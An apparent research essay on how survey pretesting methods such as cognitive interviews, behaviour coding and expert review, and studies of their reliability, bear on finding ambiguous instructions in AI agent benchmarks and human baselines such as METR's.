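In behaviour coding, coders listen to live or recorded interviews and mark each time an interviewer departs from the wording, or a respondent interrupts, asks for clarification or gives an inadequate answer. They count the marks for each question, and the researchers re-examine the questions with the most. This method applies the same criteria to every question and does not depend on anyone's memory of the interview. But the counts usually don't show why a question caused trouble, and they miss any misreading that neither the interviewer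 nor the respondent noticed, so the cane question might get no marks.

In an expert review, specialists in questionnaire design read the draft without any respondents. Some use a checklist such as the cognitive appraisal coding system, which Barbara Forsyth and Judith Lessler published in 1991. A simple checklist could follow the four stages, with the reviewer checking whether any term in a question has two meanings, whether people could know or remember the answer, whether the truth might embarrass them, and whether the options cover every case. Reviewers can also find logical errors, such as asking everyone how long they have owned their house when some rent. Willis recommends a review before the interviews begin, partly because reviewers can suggest what to probe.

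### Recording faults and revising in rounds

Willis has each interviewer type comments under the relevant question, and someone then combines the comments from all the interviews. One draft question asked how far people routinely travel for health care, but its answer options were lengths of time. All four people one interviewer tested had trouble with it. Three objected that the answer depended on the kind of provider, and the fourth answered "five miles". The interviewer asked the designers to decide what they wanted to know, and did not propose new wording.

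Written comments are hard to compare, because one interviewer may describe a symptom and another its cause. Conrad and colleagues therefore separate the interview from the analysis. Coders listen to the recordings and assign each problem to one of four types: word meaning, logic, time or calculation. They also record whether the problem arose when the respondent was understanding the question, working out the answer or fitting it to the options, which makes 12 categories in all. When junior staff tried the scheme, their agreement was about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

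Counting how many respondents had a problem is less useful, because the people in cognitive interviews are volunteers, often better educated than the public, and researchers choose them for variety. If a quarter of them stumble over a question, a quarter of the public may not. A fault that turns up only once can still be worth fixing, for example if a question makes no sense for people with a particular disease.

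The researchers revise the questionnaire and test it again on new people. Willis suggests five to ten interviews per round, or as few as four if major faults appear right away, and says that three or four rounds are usually the practical limit. Having three interviewers do three interviews each is better than having one do all nine, because the team gets more than one opinion. Early rounds often show that the researchers have not settled what they want to measure, while later ones deal with wording. Sometimes the best revision is to delete the question. When researchers asked people why they had not tested their homes for radon, a radioactive gas, many had never thought about it and tried to come up with a respectable reason, so the sponsor agreed to drop the question.

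### What statistical agencies require

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard A2* requires pretesting of new questionnaires, substantial changes to existing ones, and questions that have produced poor data. Staff must test the questions on people like the intended respondents and check that they can understand and answer them. If the survey will run in several languages, staff must test each version. The Bureau exempts questions that have already worked adequately in another survey.

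Cognitive interviews, behaviour coding and respondent debriefings all meet the requirement, as do split-panel tests, in which random groups of people get different versions of a question. Debriefing the interviewers does not. Expert review generally does not either, apparently because the Bureau does not trust specialists to predict how other people will read a question. The Bureau accepts expert review only as a last resort, when there is no time or money for anything else. Even then, the experts must write a report and agree that their review is sufficient, or the manager has to apply for a waiver.

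In 2016 the White House's Office of Management and Budget added seven standards for how federal agencies conduct cognitive interviews, in its *Statistical Policy Directive No. 2 Addendum*. Researchers must write a plan, choose respondents who suit the study's purpose and prepare an interview guide. They must analyse all the interviews systematically, so that no single case gets too much weight, and let an outsider trace each finding back to the original data. They must also write a final report and make it public if they cite the results in a publication. Under its guidelines, the opinions of expert reviewers do not count as interview data, and researchers should stop interviewing when new respondents have little to add.

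These methods remain in use. The Census Project's *FRN on Generic Clearance for Questionnaire Pretesting Research* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau has asked to extend without changes its general permission to test questionnaires. QRCA Views' *Cognitive Interviewing 101* (2026), an introduction for market researchers, still teaches the four stages and follow-up probes.

### Whether probes reveal problems or create them

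Some researchers suspect that probes lead respondents to report problems they didn't have. Garas, Blair and Conrad, in *Inside the Black Box*, distinguish between evidence-based and context-free probes. An evidence-based probe follows a sign of trouble, such as a long pause or a remark that the question is hard to answer. A context-free probe follows an answer that showed no sign of trouble.

In one transcript from Garas and colleagues, an interviewer asks how serious a threat AIDS is to a person's health, and the respondent picks "extremely serious". When the interviewer asks what he thinks the question meant, he says he is "kind of confused" and that it might depend on a person's size, age or health. The interviewer suggests that he took the question to be about the chances of dying or the speed of the disease, and he agrees. The interviewer could now report the question as faulty, although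 the respondent had answered it without any sign of difficulty. Garas and colleagues worry that survey designers will act on such reports, which rarely include the conversation behind them. An unnecessary revision wastes time and may introduce a new fault, and in a repeated survey it makes the results harder to compare with earlier years.

To see how convincing such problems are, Garas and colleagues had independent judges assess 20 interviews by four experienced interviewers. In 23 of the 29 cases where a respondent described a problem after an evidence-based probe, at least one judge agreed that there was a problem. After a context-free probe, at least one judge agreed in 14 of 26 cases. The numbers are small, and the comparison favours evidence-based probes because the judges had also seen an earlier sign of trouble in those cases. Judges may also miss real problems because, as Garas and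 colleagues acknowledge, people can have a problem without noticing or showing it.

Conrad and colleagues propose that interviewers mostly listen, and probe only under set conditions. After a long silence, the interviewer asks what the respondent was thinking about. If the respondent changes an answer, the interviewer asks what prompted the change. If the respondent asks what the question means, the interviewer asks how they would interpret it if nobody could explain it. Conrad and Blair found that limiting probes this way turned up fewer problems but identified them more reliably.

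Willis defends freer probing, arguing that a cognitive interview need not resemble an ordinary survey interview because it examines the questions rather than collecting data. Willis also argues that thinking aloud is no more natural than answering probes. Willis accepts that probes can bias people but thinks neutral wording keeps the risk small, and that the most productive probes often come up during the conversation, as a therapist's questions do.

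The question about strenuous work supports Willis on one point. An office worker who promptly answered "1–4 hours" would have shown no sign of trouble, so an interviewer who probed only at such signs might never have asked what the person did all day. But this probe, unlike the one in the AIDS interview, asked for facts about the respondent's job, which the interviewer could compare with the answer, and it gave the respondent no reason to look for something wrong with the question.

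## How well survey pretests find problems

Willis and Conrad can disagree about probing partly because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real questionnaire. To evaluate pretests, researchers have repeated a method to see whether it gives the same results, asked independent judges to check its findings, and planted faults for it to find. They have also checked whether the questions flagged in a pretest are the ones that later produce bad data.

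### Several methods on the same questions

In 1994, Stanley Presser and Johnny Blair repeatedly tested one questionnaire with pilot tests, behaviour coding, cognitive interviews and expert panels. According to Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau's summary in *Evaluating Survey Questions* (2012), the expert panels found the most problems and were the most cost-effective. Cognitive interviews found more problems than pilot tests or behaviour coding.

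Pilot tests and behaviour coding were best at finding problems for interviewers, while cognitive interviews and expert panels were best at finding problems for the people analysing the data. The most common problem was that respondents understood a question differently from its author. Behaviour coding gave the most consistent results from one trial to the next. Expert panels were also fairly consistent, and cognitive interviews less so.

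Later comparisons only partly agree. In a 1999 study by Willis and two colleagues, expert review again found the most problems. The researchers also calculated how often each question caused trouble and compared the results across two rounds of testing. The correlation was 0.79 for behaviour coding and 0.68 for cognitive interviews by two organisations, so the interviews were more repeatable than in Presser and Blair's study. In 2001, three organisations each tested three questionnaires. Experts and cognitive interviews found about the same number of problems, but in different questions. In 2005, Jansen and Hak found more problems with three-step test interviews than with expert review. The experts had not expected some of these problems, because they affected people with unusual drinking habits.

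In the 2001 comparison, reviewers using a formal checklist found the most problems, but the checklist also encouraged them to flag minor ones, so a longer list is not necessarily better. Yan and colleagues point out that studies like these rarely show whether the reported problems make survey answers less accurate.

### Listeners who disagree

Someone has to judge whether what a respondent says in a cognitive interview reveals a problem. To measure how far people agree on this, Conrad and Blair had eight interviewers each conduct five interviews using a 49-question survey. Four interviewers were experienced and probed as they normally did. The other four were junior staff trained to probe only after a sign of trouble, such as a long silence. Four coders then listened to all 40 interviews and noted every problem they heard.

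When an interviewer and a coder judged the same answer, their agreement on whether it showed a problem averaged only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.24 for interviews with free probing and 0.38 for those with restricted probing. The coders reported 0.42 problems per question counting those that any coder saw, 0.09 counting those that at least two saw (about a fifth as many), and 0.004 counting those that all four saw.

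The experienced interviewers reported 1.5 times as many problems as the junior ones. The extra problems could be real ones that the junior staff missed, or false alarms. Low agreement makes false alarms more likely but doesn't prove that the extra problems were false alarms. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the probing rule from that of experience, because Conrad and Blair did not think experienced interviewers could unlearn their usual technique.

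Garas and colleagues studied 20 interviews, apparently those conducted by the experienced group. Of the 987 probes in them, 405 were about the meaning of a word or phrase. The researchers examined 257 exchanges in which the respondent gave a relevant reply to such a probe, and the respondent described a specific problem in only 26 of them. A low yield can still be informative, because it is useful to know when people understood a term. Of the 26 problems reported without any earlier sign of trouble, 7 were accepted by at least two of the four judges, compared with 16 of the 29 where the respondent had already shown difficulty.

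In a later article, *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, Blair and Conrad (2009) again report poor agreement among judges about individual answers. Across all the interviews, however, the judges reached fairly consistent conclusions about which questions most needed repair. A designer can therefore trust a pattern across several interviews more than one listener's judgment of one answer.

### Putting a reading into someone's head

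The best recent evidence on false alarms comes from a randomised experiment reported in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analysed 67 interviews, in English or Spanish, about a draft health survey. They invented an unlikely interpretation of each of 45 questions. One question asked how important it is that people are judged by their own actions and not those of their families. In 41 interviews, the interviewer followed this question with a leading probe: "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" In the other 26, the interviewer asked who the respondent had pictured doing the judging.

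| Response to the probe | Leading probe | Open probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the unlikely reading | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| Gave it along with another reading | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Gave a different reading | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| Simply said no | 41.6% | not possible |

People were four times as likely to give only the unlikely reading after a leading probe as after an open one, but only twice as likely to mention it at all (45.2% against 22.8%). If the open probe reveals what people really thought, between half and three quarters of the agreement with the leading probes was spurious. That assumption may be too strong, since people can have a reading in mind without volunteering it. Conrad and colleagues think people are unlikely to have forgotten their reading, because the probe came so soon after the question.

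Leading probes swayed people without a bachelor's degree much more than graduates. People without a degree agreed with the unlikely reading 53% of the time after a leading probe and 21% of the time after an open one. For graduates, the figures were 31% and 26%. Professionals who test agent tasks may be similarly hard to lead, although nobody in this experiment was discussing their own field.

The experiment also suggests that interview analysts can classify how a respondent understood a question more consistently than they can judge whether an answer shows a problem. Two coders working separately agreed at 0.83 on the respondent's reading, compared with 0.31 in the other study on whether an answer showed a problem. This gap is only suggestive, because the studies used different questions and short scripted probes make coding easier. Still, for an agent task, an analyst could record how each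 tester understood the instruction and compare that with the reading used for scoring, rather than judge whether the tester sounded confused.

### How many interviews are enough?

Suppose that a fault affects a proportion p of people, and that an interview always reveals it when it occurs. One interview then misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If the interviews are independent, n interviews all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability P that at least one reveals it is therefore

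P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In practice a misreading can occur without anyone noticing. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, call the chance of noticing it d. An interview then reveals the fault with probability dp, and the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − dp)^n

For a fault that affects 10% or 30% of people, the formula gives these chances of finding it:

| Fault | 5 interviews | 15 interviews | 30 interviews |
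|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, always noticed | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| p = 0.1, noticed half the time | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| p = 0.3, always noticed | 83% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| p = 0.3, noticed half the time | 56% | 91% | 99% |

Five interviews will probably reveal a fault that affects 30% of people, but will probably miss one that affects 10%. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of people, a researcher needs 65 interviews if each interview with an affected person has a 90% chance of revealing it, and 148 if that chance is 40%.

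These figures assume that the people interviewed are a random sample of the eventual respondents, which volunteers are not. An unrepresentative sample can help if researchers deliberately recruit people likely to have trouble, as with the cane users, or people who are good at describing their thoughts, but it hurts if the people who would misread a question never take part. The figures also assume that the interviews are independent. An interviewer who has decided which questions are bad may keep noticing the same faults and overlook others, so each further interview adds less than the formula predicts.

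When d is zero, the formula is no help, and changing the pretest method helps far more than adding testers. For the unstated function name in pylint-4551, p is close to 1, but d is zero if testers only paraphrase the issue, so even a hundred interviews will not find the problem. If someone runs a tester's code against the tests, d is close to 1 and one tester is probably enough.

### Ninety interviews with a damaged questionnaire

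Blair and Conrad also tested the effect of sample size directly. They took 60 questions from major surveys and rewrote each one to contain at least one fault. Ten interviewers, who did not know about the planted faults, conducted nine interviews each. Two coders working together found 210 different problems in the 90 interviews. Blair and Conrad then drew many random samples of different sizes from the interviews to see how many of the 210 problems each sample would have revealed.

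Samples of five interviews revealed an average of 47 problems, or 22% of the total. Ten interviews revealed about a third, 20 revealed half, and 50 revealed 80%. Serious problems tended to show up sooner, but even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of the serious problems had less than a 50% chance of being found.

The results also show that using one average value in the formula can overestimate how many problems interviews will find. Each interview revealed about 13 of the 210 problems on average, or 6%. If every problem had a 6% chance of showing up in each interview, 20 interviews would reveal 72% of the problems. They actually revealed only half, because common problems showed up repeatedly while many rare ones were missed.

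The experiment may exaggerate the benefit of large samples. The 210 problems include some that the coders heard in only one interview, and the earlier work on agreement suggests that some of these were false alarms, which accumulate as the number of interviews grows. The ratings of seriousness are also rough, since they are averages from three experts whose scores had a mean correlation of only 0.23. Even so, the planted faults were real changes to the wording, and the general result that a handful of interviews finds the common problems but misses many others agrees with the formula.

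Time is a bigger obstacle to pretesting for agent tasks than for surveys. The average interview in this experiment took 34 minutes and covered dozens of questions. If a person needs an hour to complete one agent task, testing a benchmark of 100 tasks with 15 people per task would take 1,500 hours.

### Do the problems predict bad data?

A survey question can sound awkward and still produce accurate answers. Yan and colleagues therefore compared two common pretest methods with statistical measures of data quality. They used 15 questions in five groups of three, with the questions in each group meant to measure the same thing. In two of the groups, they deliberately made one question worse. For example, two questions asked whether people in the area are willing to help "their neighbors", and the third asked more vaguely about helping "other people".

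Four experts rated every question, and interviewers conducted 45 cognitive interviews, 15 for each question. The questions also went into web surveys, the first with 3,000 respondents and another with 2,410. About five weeks after the first survey, 2,020 of the respondents answered the same six questions again. Yan and colleagues measured reliability by how closely the two sets of answers matched, and validity by how closely the answers to each question followed answers to a related one. They also estimated error rates with latent class analysis, a statistical method that infers people's true categories from their answers to several questions.

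The methods often ranked the questions differently and sometimes contradicted each other. However, the experts' ratings agreed fairly well with the estimated error rates, and the cognitive interviews agreed fairly well with the validity estimates. The study was small, with only five groups of three questions, and three questions can be ranked in only six ways. The statistical measures also had weaknesses. For example, someone who misreads a question the same way both times will give answers that count as reliable.

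Maitland (2015), in *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions*, had a better standard for some questions, because earlier researchers had checked people's answers against records. Maitland, who worked on several of these comparisons with Presser, calculated how much of the variation in accuracy between questions each method could explain:

| Method | Variation in accuracy explained |
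|---|---|
| Expert review | 36% |
| Formal checklist | 10% |
| Cognitive interviews | 7% |
| Expert review and cognitive interviews | 41% |

The expert reviews were by far the best single predictor, although the Census Bureau's policy is to accept expert review only as a last resort. Cognitive interviews added something the experts had missed, but the checklist added nothing once the other two were included.

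The ranking changed when Maitland used the methods to predict trouble in a survey of 88 questions. Cognitive interviews best predicted which questions respondents would leave unanswered. Maitland needed reports of unclear meaning from all three methods to predict how often respondents would ask for clarification, the closest of these measures to ambiguity. A computer program that looks for difficult wording did worse than any of the three methods.

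Maitland also tried to predict how consistently people answered 53 of the questions when asked again two weeks later. The best predictors were warnings about memory, sensitive topics and answer options, and an overall quality score from another computer program for questions about opinions. Warnings about unclear terms were not among them. One would expect this if people tend to misread a question the same way each time, but the result does not prove that they do.

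Finding a real problem does not guarantee that a revision will fix it. Yan and colleagues describe a randomised telephone survey from 2004 that compared original questions with versions revised after pretesting. Questions that had looked bad in the pretest also caused problems in the field. Interviewers reported that the revisions reduced respondents' problems but created more problems for interviewers. Behaviour coding showed no significant improvement. In another 2004 study, three teams revised a questionnaire after their own cognitive interviews, and only one team's version had fewer problems than the original when retested. Task instructions therefore also need to be retested after they are revised.

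### Does thinking aloud change the result?

Anyone who uses one session both to test an instruction and to measure performance needs to know whether thinking aloud affects performance. The experiments described earlier gave conflicting results. In 2011 Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently.

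Simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). People asked to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who worked silently. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

These results support Ericsson and Simon's distinction between voicing thoughts and explaining them. A tester asked to justify every step might notice an ambiguity that would otherwise have caused a failure. That helps find faults but would make a human baseline too high. Even plain thinking aloud could lengthen the human times behind METR's time horizons. An average effect close to zero doesn't rule out effects on particular tasks, and it doesn't show whether people's comments reveal misreadings they are unaware of.

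### Letting the interviewer explain

In a standardised interview, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written and avoids explaining it, so that every respondent gets the same wording. In Conrad's example of how this can go wrong, a respondent is asked whether they had more than one job last week. They say that they babysit for two families and ask whether that is one job or two. An interviewer who may clarify can reply that, in this survey, it is one job with two employers, but a strictly standardised interviewer has to let the respondent decide.

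Michael Schober and Conrad tested the two approaches in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. Professional interviewers telephoned 43 participants and asked them 12 questions from large US government surveys about housing, work and purchases. The participants answered from fictional descriptions, such as floor plans and receipts, so the researchers knew every correct answer.

Some interviewers had to follow the standardised rules. If a participant asked what a word meant, these interviewers could repeat the question but not give the survey's definition. The others could explain the survey's definitions in their own words, when asked or when they thought the participant had misunderstood.

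The researchers also varied how easily the descriptions fitted the questions. One question was whether a household had bought any furniture. The receipt was for an end table in the straightforward version and for a floor lamp in the complicated one. Many people might call a floor lamp furniture, but the survey's definition excludes it.

| Interview | Straightforward cases | Complicated cases |
|---|---|---|
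| Strictly standardised | 97% correct | 28% correct |
| Clarification allowed | 98% correct | 87% correct |

Clarification made almost no difference to accuracy in the straightforward cases but raised it by 59 percentage points in the complicated ones. It helped both when participants asked for it and when interviewers offered it unprompted. Interviews with clarification took more than three times as long.

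In the earlier formula, c is the chance of answering correctly once the question is understood, and the straightforward cases put it at about 0.97. A score of 28% on the complicated cases then implies a q of about 0.29. This assumes the complicated cases are no harder once people know the definition, which seems reasonable because the remaining task was so simple. The researchers chose the complicated cases to be troublesome, so this does not estimate how often people misread ordinary surveys.

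The experiment also shows that a pretest can miss an ambiguity if it uses the wrong cases. Someone who tested the furniture question only on people who had bought tables would think it was clear. DeepSWE's `csv-stream:` instruction is likewise unclear only when a file name contains a colon. To find such ambiguities, testers need to encounter these cases or an interviewer has to ask about them.

For agent tasks, giving clarification only to people during scoring creates the false gap described earlier. Answering testers' questions during a pretest doesn't cause this problem, and each question points to a possible fault to investigate. But testers should first say how they would proceed without an answer, because an immediate explanation would hide how they understood the instruction.

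### Which methods catch faults systematically?

A systematic method for catching ambiguous instructions would find most of them, raise few false alarms and give similar results when another team used it. None of the survey methods has met all three standards.

Expert review has the strongest case for use on every task, because it is cheap and predicted accuracy best in Maitland's comparison. One expert is not enough, though. Blair and Conrad cite a 2010 study in which six experts disagreed, but their average ratings still identified the questions that people answered less accurately. Questionnaire experts may also be better at judging survey questions than programmers are at judging task instructions. Three developers reviewed each task with its tests in front of them, and they still approved pylint-4551.

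Behaviour coding gives repeatable results, but it misses people who confidently misunderstand. It is therefore better suited to finding instructions that make testers hesitate or ask questions than to confirming that the other instructions are clear.

Cognitive interviews can reveal how a person understood an instruction and why, which helps in deciding how to fix it. A round usually includes five to ten people, so it is likely to catch common misreadings but miss many rarer ones. The interviews find faults systematically only when the faults affect a large share of readers and the interviewer has some way of noticing them.

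Conventional pilot tests have the weakest record in these comparisons. Pilot tests of agent tasks have an advantage over those of most surveys because the tester produces finished work that the evaluator can run through the grader. A confident misreading that would go unnoticed in a survey can then show up as a failed attempt. The survey experiments do not measure how often this would catch a faulty instruction, and someone would still have to find out whether the tester failed because of the instruction or for lack of skill.

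## What human baselining does about unclear instructions

A human baseline includes most of what a pilot test does, since people work from the real instructions and submit their work to the real grader. But evaluators collect baselines to learn how well or how fast people do the tasks, and they handle failures with that purpose in mind. Published procedures also differ in who tries the tasks, whether they may ask questions, and whether anyone finds out how they understood the instructions.

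### METR's baselines

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the baselines behind METR's time horizons. The 170 tasks come from three suites. HCAST has 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, with instructions of a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks of eight hours each. The other 66 are questions that take under a minute, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

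For the longer tasks, METR hires outside professionals, who work in the same software environment as the agents. METR records their screens and audio so reviewers can check for cheating. On HCAST, it pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. According to its methods page, METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the agents, and the page describes no way for them to ask what an instruction means. That avoids the false gap between human and agent performance that appears when only people may ask.

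The collection is large, with over 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours. On the short questions, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 did, so people failed nearly half the time. (An appendix sets the same 286 successes against about 460 attempts on HCAST alone, which would mean that 38% failed.)

METR rates the length of an HCAST task by the geometric mean of the successful times and ignores the failures. Kwa and colleagues explain that estimating how the chance of success rises with time spent would take far more baselines per task. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes that do not apply to models, which seemed to account for a substantial share of the human failures. Some people lacked the expertise, and others gave up for reasons METR could not identify, perhaps interruptions or boredom. The pay scheme encouraged giving up, since a baseliner who was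 stuck could earn more by guessing quickly or moving on to another task.

These are good reasons to leave failures out of time estimates. But a person who cannot tell what a task requires also has good reason to give up early, and in METR's data that person looks the same as one who got bored. A failed baseline may be the best evidence an evaluator gets that an instruction is unclear, because it comes from a skilled reader who did not write the task.

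Suppose that ten baseliners attempt a task whose instruction has two reasonable readings. Five take the scored reading and pass in about two hours. The other five take the other reading, do equally good work in the same time, and fail. METR's method counts only the successes, so it gives this task a length of two hours, the same as a clear task that all ten pass. An agent that takes the other reading then counts as failing a two-hour task, which lowers its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look too short and models too weak, especially if people fail for reasons that also affect models, "for example, if some of the tasks require guessing". They have least confidence in the ratings of the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed.

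METR did treat failures as evidence about the task in one part of the suite. It prepared an initial set of 71 short questions without running any models on them, then had three or four employees try each one. It dropped every question that more than one person failed, which left 66. This is a pretest, but a coarse one. With four testers, a question that half of all readers would fail has a 69% chance of being removed. The chance falls to 35% if three in ten would fail it, and to 5% if one in ten would. The rule also removes questions that are clear but hard.

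METR's researchers also watched and annotated 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues treat this as fixed overhead that makes short times hard to interpret. That may be all it is, but a survey researcher who saw respondents spend half an interview on the wording would want to know why.

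### The same issue read by an insider and an outsider

A smaller experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how much a reader's background can matter. On several issues from one of METR's own code repositories, contractors from the baseliner pool took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code.

One issue consisted of a short title and the sentence "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." (Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling the data.) A maintainer fixed it in 20 minutes and got full marks. A contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25, meaning the code needed minor changes before merging. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 scored zero on all five of their attempts.

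A maintainer would know which weights the sentence refers to and where they belong. The contractor may have misunderstood the request, or understood it and struggled with unfamiliar code. The time and the score fit either explanation, so somebody would have had to ask the contractor which was right.

### A contributor's playtest

METR also pays outsiders to write tasks, and one contributor describes the process in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. METR required the contributor to recruit and manage a playtester, someone who would try the task before METR used it. No baseliner completed the task, so METR had to estimate its length, mainly from the hours the playtester reported. Both the contributor and the playtester earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor says both were honest but finds the incentive worrying, and adds that METR's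 data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

The complaint is about time estimates, which seem to have little effect on METR's main result. The trend hardly changed when the contributor repeated the analysis without the estimated tasks.

This arrangement has a different weakness as a check on instructions, which is that the task's author chose the tester and supervised the work. A playtest is a natural place to discover that instructions can be interpreted in more than one way, because it is the first time an outsider reads the task. But an author can easily clear up a confusion in conversation without changing the text, much as a survey interviewer might reword a bad question. The contributor mentions a report of the tester's hours, but no report of what the tester found unclear.

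METR relied on estimates for 21 HCAST tasks. Long tasks are the most likely to end up in this group, since METR paid for at most eight hours per attempt. A task that every baseliner misread would end up there too.

### Hours spent on the agent's instructions

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, tested whether code that passes the tests is also good enough to merge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of attempts, but none of the 15 solutions researchers reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

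No baseliners took part. The human times came from the projects' maintainers, who had done the work during an earlier study. The researchers read every issue and concluded that none needed private knowledge. They also spent a few hours refining the agent's instructions, mostly the parts about testing its work and submitting it correctly. Survey researchers use a similar process when they try the wording, see what goes wrong and revise it. But these revisions concerned the general procedure, and METR does not report any changes to the issues. If anything in an issue is ambiguous, METR's prompt instructs the agent to search the project and warns that it may have to guess.

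Three examples in an appendix show how hard it is to judge an issue's clarity when the solution is available. METR calls one issue "specific and unambiguous". The issue asks for a JavaScript function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, and says that the behaviour should not match the built-in `slice` function. It never mentions negative positions, but the tests require them to count from the end of the text, as they do in `slice`. The agent guessed this correctly and passed.

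Another issue is a request for Hypothesis, a library that generates test data, to support a new kind of type. Two of the tests check that a generator the user has registered for such a type takes priority, a requirement the issue does not mention. The agent failed both, and METR recorded this as missing core functionality. But the agent saw a maintainer's comment that suggested handling the new type much like an existing one and linked to the code for the existing one. If that code gives registered generators priority, a careful reader would have found the requirement, and the failure is the agent's fault.

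In the last example, the researchers say that the instructions leave the right behaviour unclear. The task is to call a given function on each element of an array. The agent's version returns the array, while the maintainer's returns nothing, and the two versions treat empty slots differently. The tests check neither difference, so the ambiguity did no harm.

### Equal wording and public disclosure

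*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes that evaluators compare AI systems with people on ten mental abilities, such as attention and reasoning. A large sample of adults, representative of the population but with at least a secondary education, would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools.

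Giving everyone the same wording is fair in one sense, but people may still understand it differently. Schober and Conrad's standardised interviewers asked everyone the same question, and people still misapplied it in most of the complicated cases. Burnell and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they list the quality of the prompt among the sources of uncertainty in a score. They also recommend testing each ability with several tasks in different formats, which would limit the damage from any one badly worded task. A large sample would help too, because if 30 of 100 people gave the same wrong answer, an evaluator would have good reason to reread the question. However, the proposal does not include asking any of those people what they thought the question meant.

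A reporting standard can make such checks visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should disclose about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. If the developer collected a human baseline, the report should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how participants were recruited and motivated, any important difference between the human and AI versions of the test, and any problems, such as participants who did not follow the instructions.

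That last item comes closest to covering unclear wording, but under it the problem counts as a failing of the participants. Someone who follows a different reasonable reading will look like someone who did not follow the instructions. The checklist has no item on how participants understood the tasks.

One of the sample texts that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers to imitate includes a pilot test. In this invented example, three experts who are not among the 15 baseliners try the test first, and the evaluators use the result to set the time limit. The evaluators could also have asked these experts which questions they found unclear.

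### Participants who may ask

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) includes vagueness as part of the test. A language model has to build an agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices. The model starts with a broad description and must question a simulated customer, played by another model, to learn the details.

For each of the seven tasks, two people who had not written it made an attempt under similar conditions. They could question the same simulated customer, had about four hours, and could use Claude Code. Afterwards they rated the task's difficulty and reflected on how it had gone. Srivastava and colleagues report every attempt, including the poor ones.

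The participants used a median of more than 20 turns of clarification per attempt and returned to the customer throughout the work. They obtained 83% of the requirements, compared with 65% for the best model, Claude Opus 5. Since the models could ask questions too, the gap partly reflects how well they ask. The participants said their most common mistake was proceeding on an unchecked assumption or with incomplete information.

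These transcripts and reflections record much more of what people understood than METR's times do, but they did not settle whether the tasks were fair. In the compliance task, where the agent has to find policy violations in documents, both participants obtained every requirement on the list but scored only 0.66 and 0.43. From these results alone, the task looks hard.

Another check by Srivastava and colleagues points to a different cause. They had a model judge whether each correct answer follows from the supplied policy documents. For invoices, 59 of 60 did, and both participants scored 0.99. For compliance, only 28 of 50 did, because the answers came from an existing dataset that defines its categories more broadly than the policy does. A person could therefore understand the policy perfectly and still lose marks. Srivastava and colleagues note that the judge may have made mistakes in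 both directions, so the 28 is a rough figure.

AppSci-Bench also has a formal pretest for a different fault. Before an agent or a person attempts a scored run, every task must pass four checks, which mainly look for leaked answers and signs that the agent recognises the source benchmark. An automatic scan flagged 348 possible leaks, and a person reviewed them all and found no real ones. Evaluators will evidently check tasks by hand before scoring when they consider a fault serious enough.

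### Graders who wrote down their readings

The fullest written record of how people interpreted agent tasks comes from people who graded the agents' work. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three of the paper's authors judged whether AI-written programs met 365 requirements across 55 tasks. The team had tried to make every requirement explicit and easy to answer with yes or no, and two people had reviewed the whole set in turn. The team then deliberately gave the graders minimal instructions to see how much individual judgement would vary.

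Pairs of graders disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the verdicts. The rules each grader wrote down afterwards differed in ways that affect the result. One required the code to run and do its job, and would work out how to start the program if necessary. Another judged the code by reading it, without running anything. One grader accepted a program trained on fake data as a successful finish, while another rejected any run whose last message from the computer contained an error.

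Survey researchers would recognise this as a retrospective debriefing. Its usual weakness is that people may tidy up their reasons afterwards, and here the graders were also authors who knew the project. The debriefing still revealed several different readings of requirements that had already passed two reviews. The three graders then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which took 28.5 hours of their time on top of the 58 they had spent grading. Zhuge and colleagues used the consensus as the final verdicts, whereas a survey team would have used the disagreements to rewrite the requirements.

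### Current practice beside a survey pretest

The table compares these procedures with a cognitive interview.

| Practice | Who takes part | Instructions | Questions | Record of understanding | Failures or disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive interview | People like the future respondents | Draft wording | Evidence of a possible fault | Main purpose | Lead to revision and a retest |
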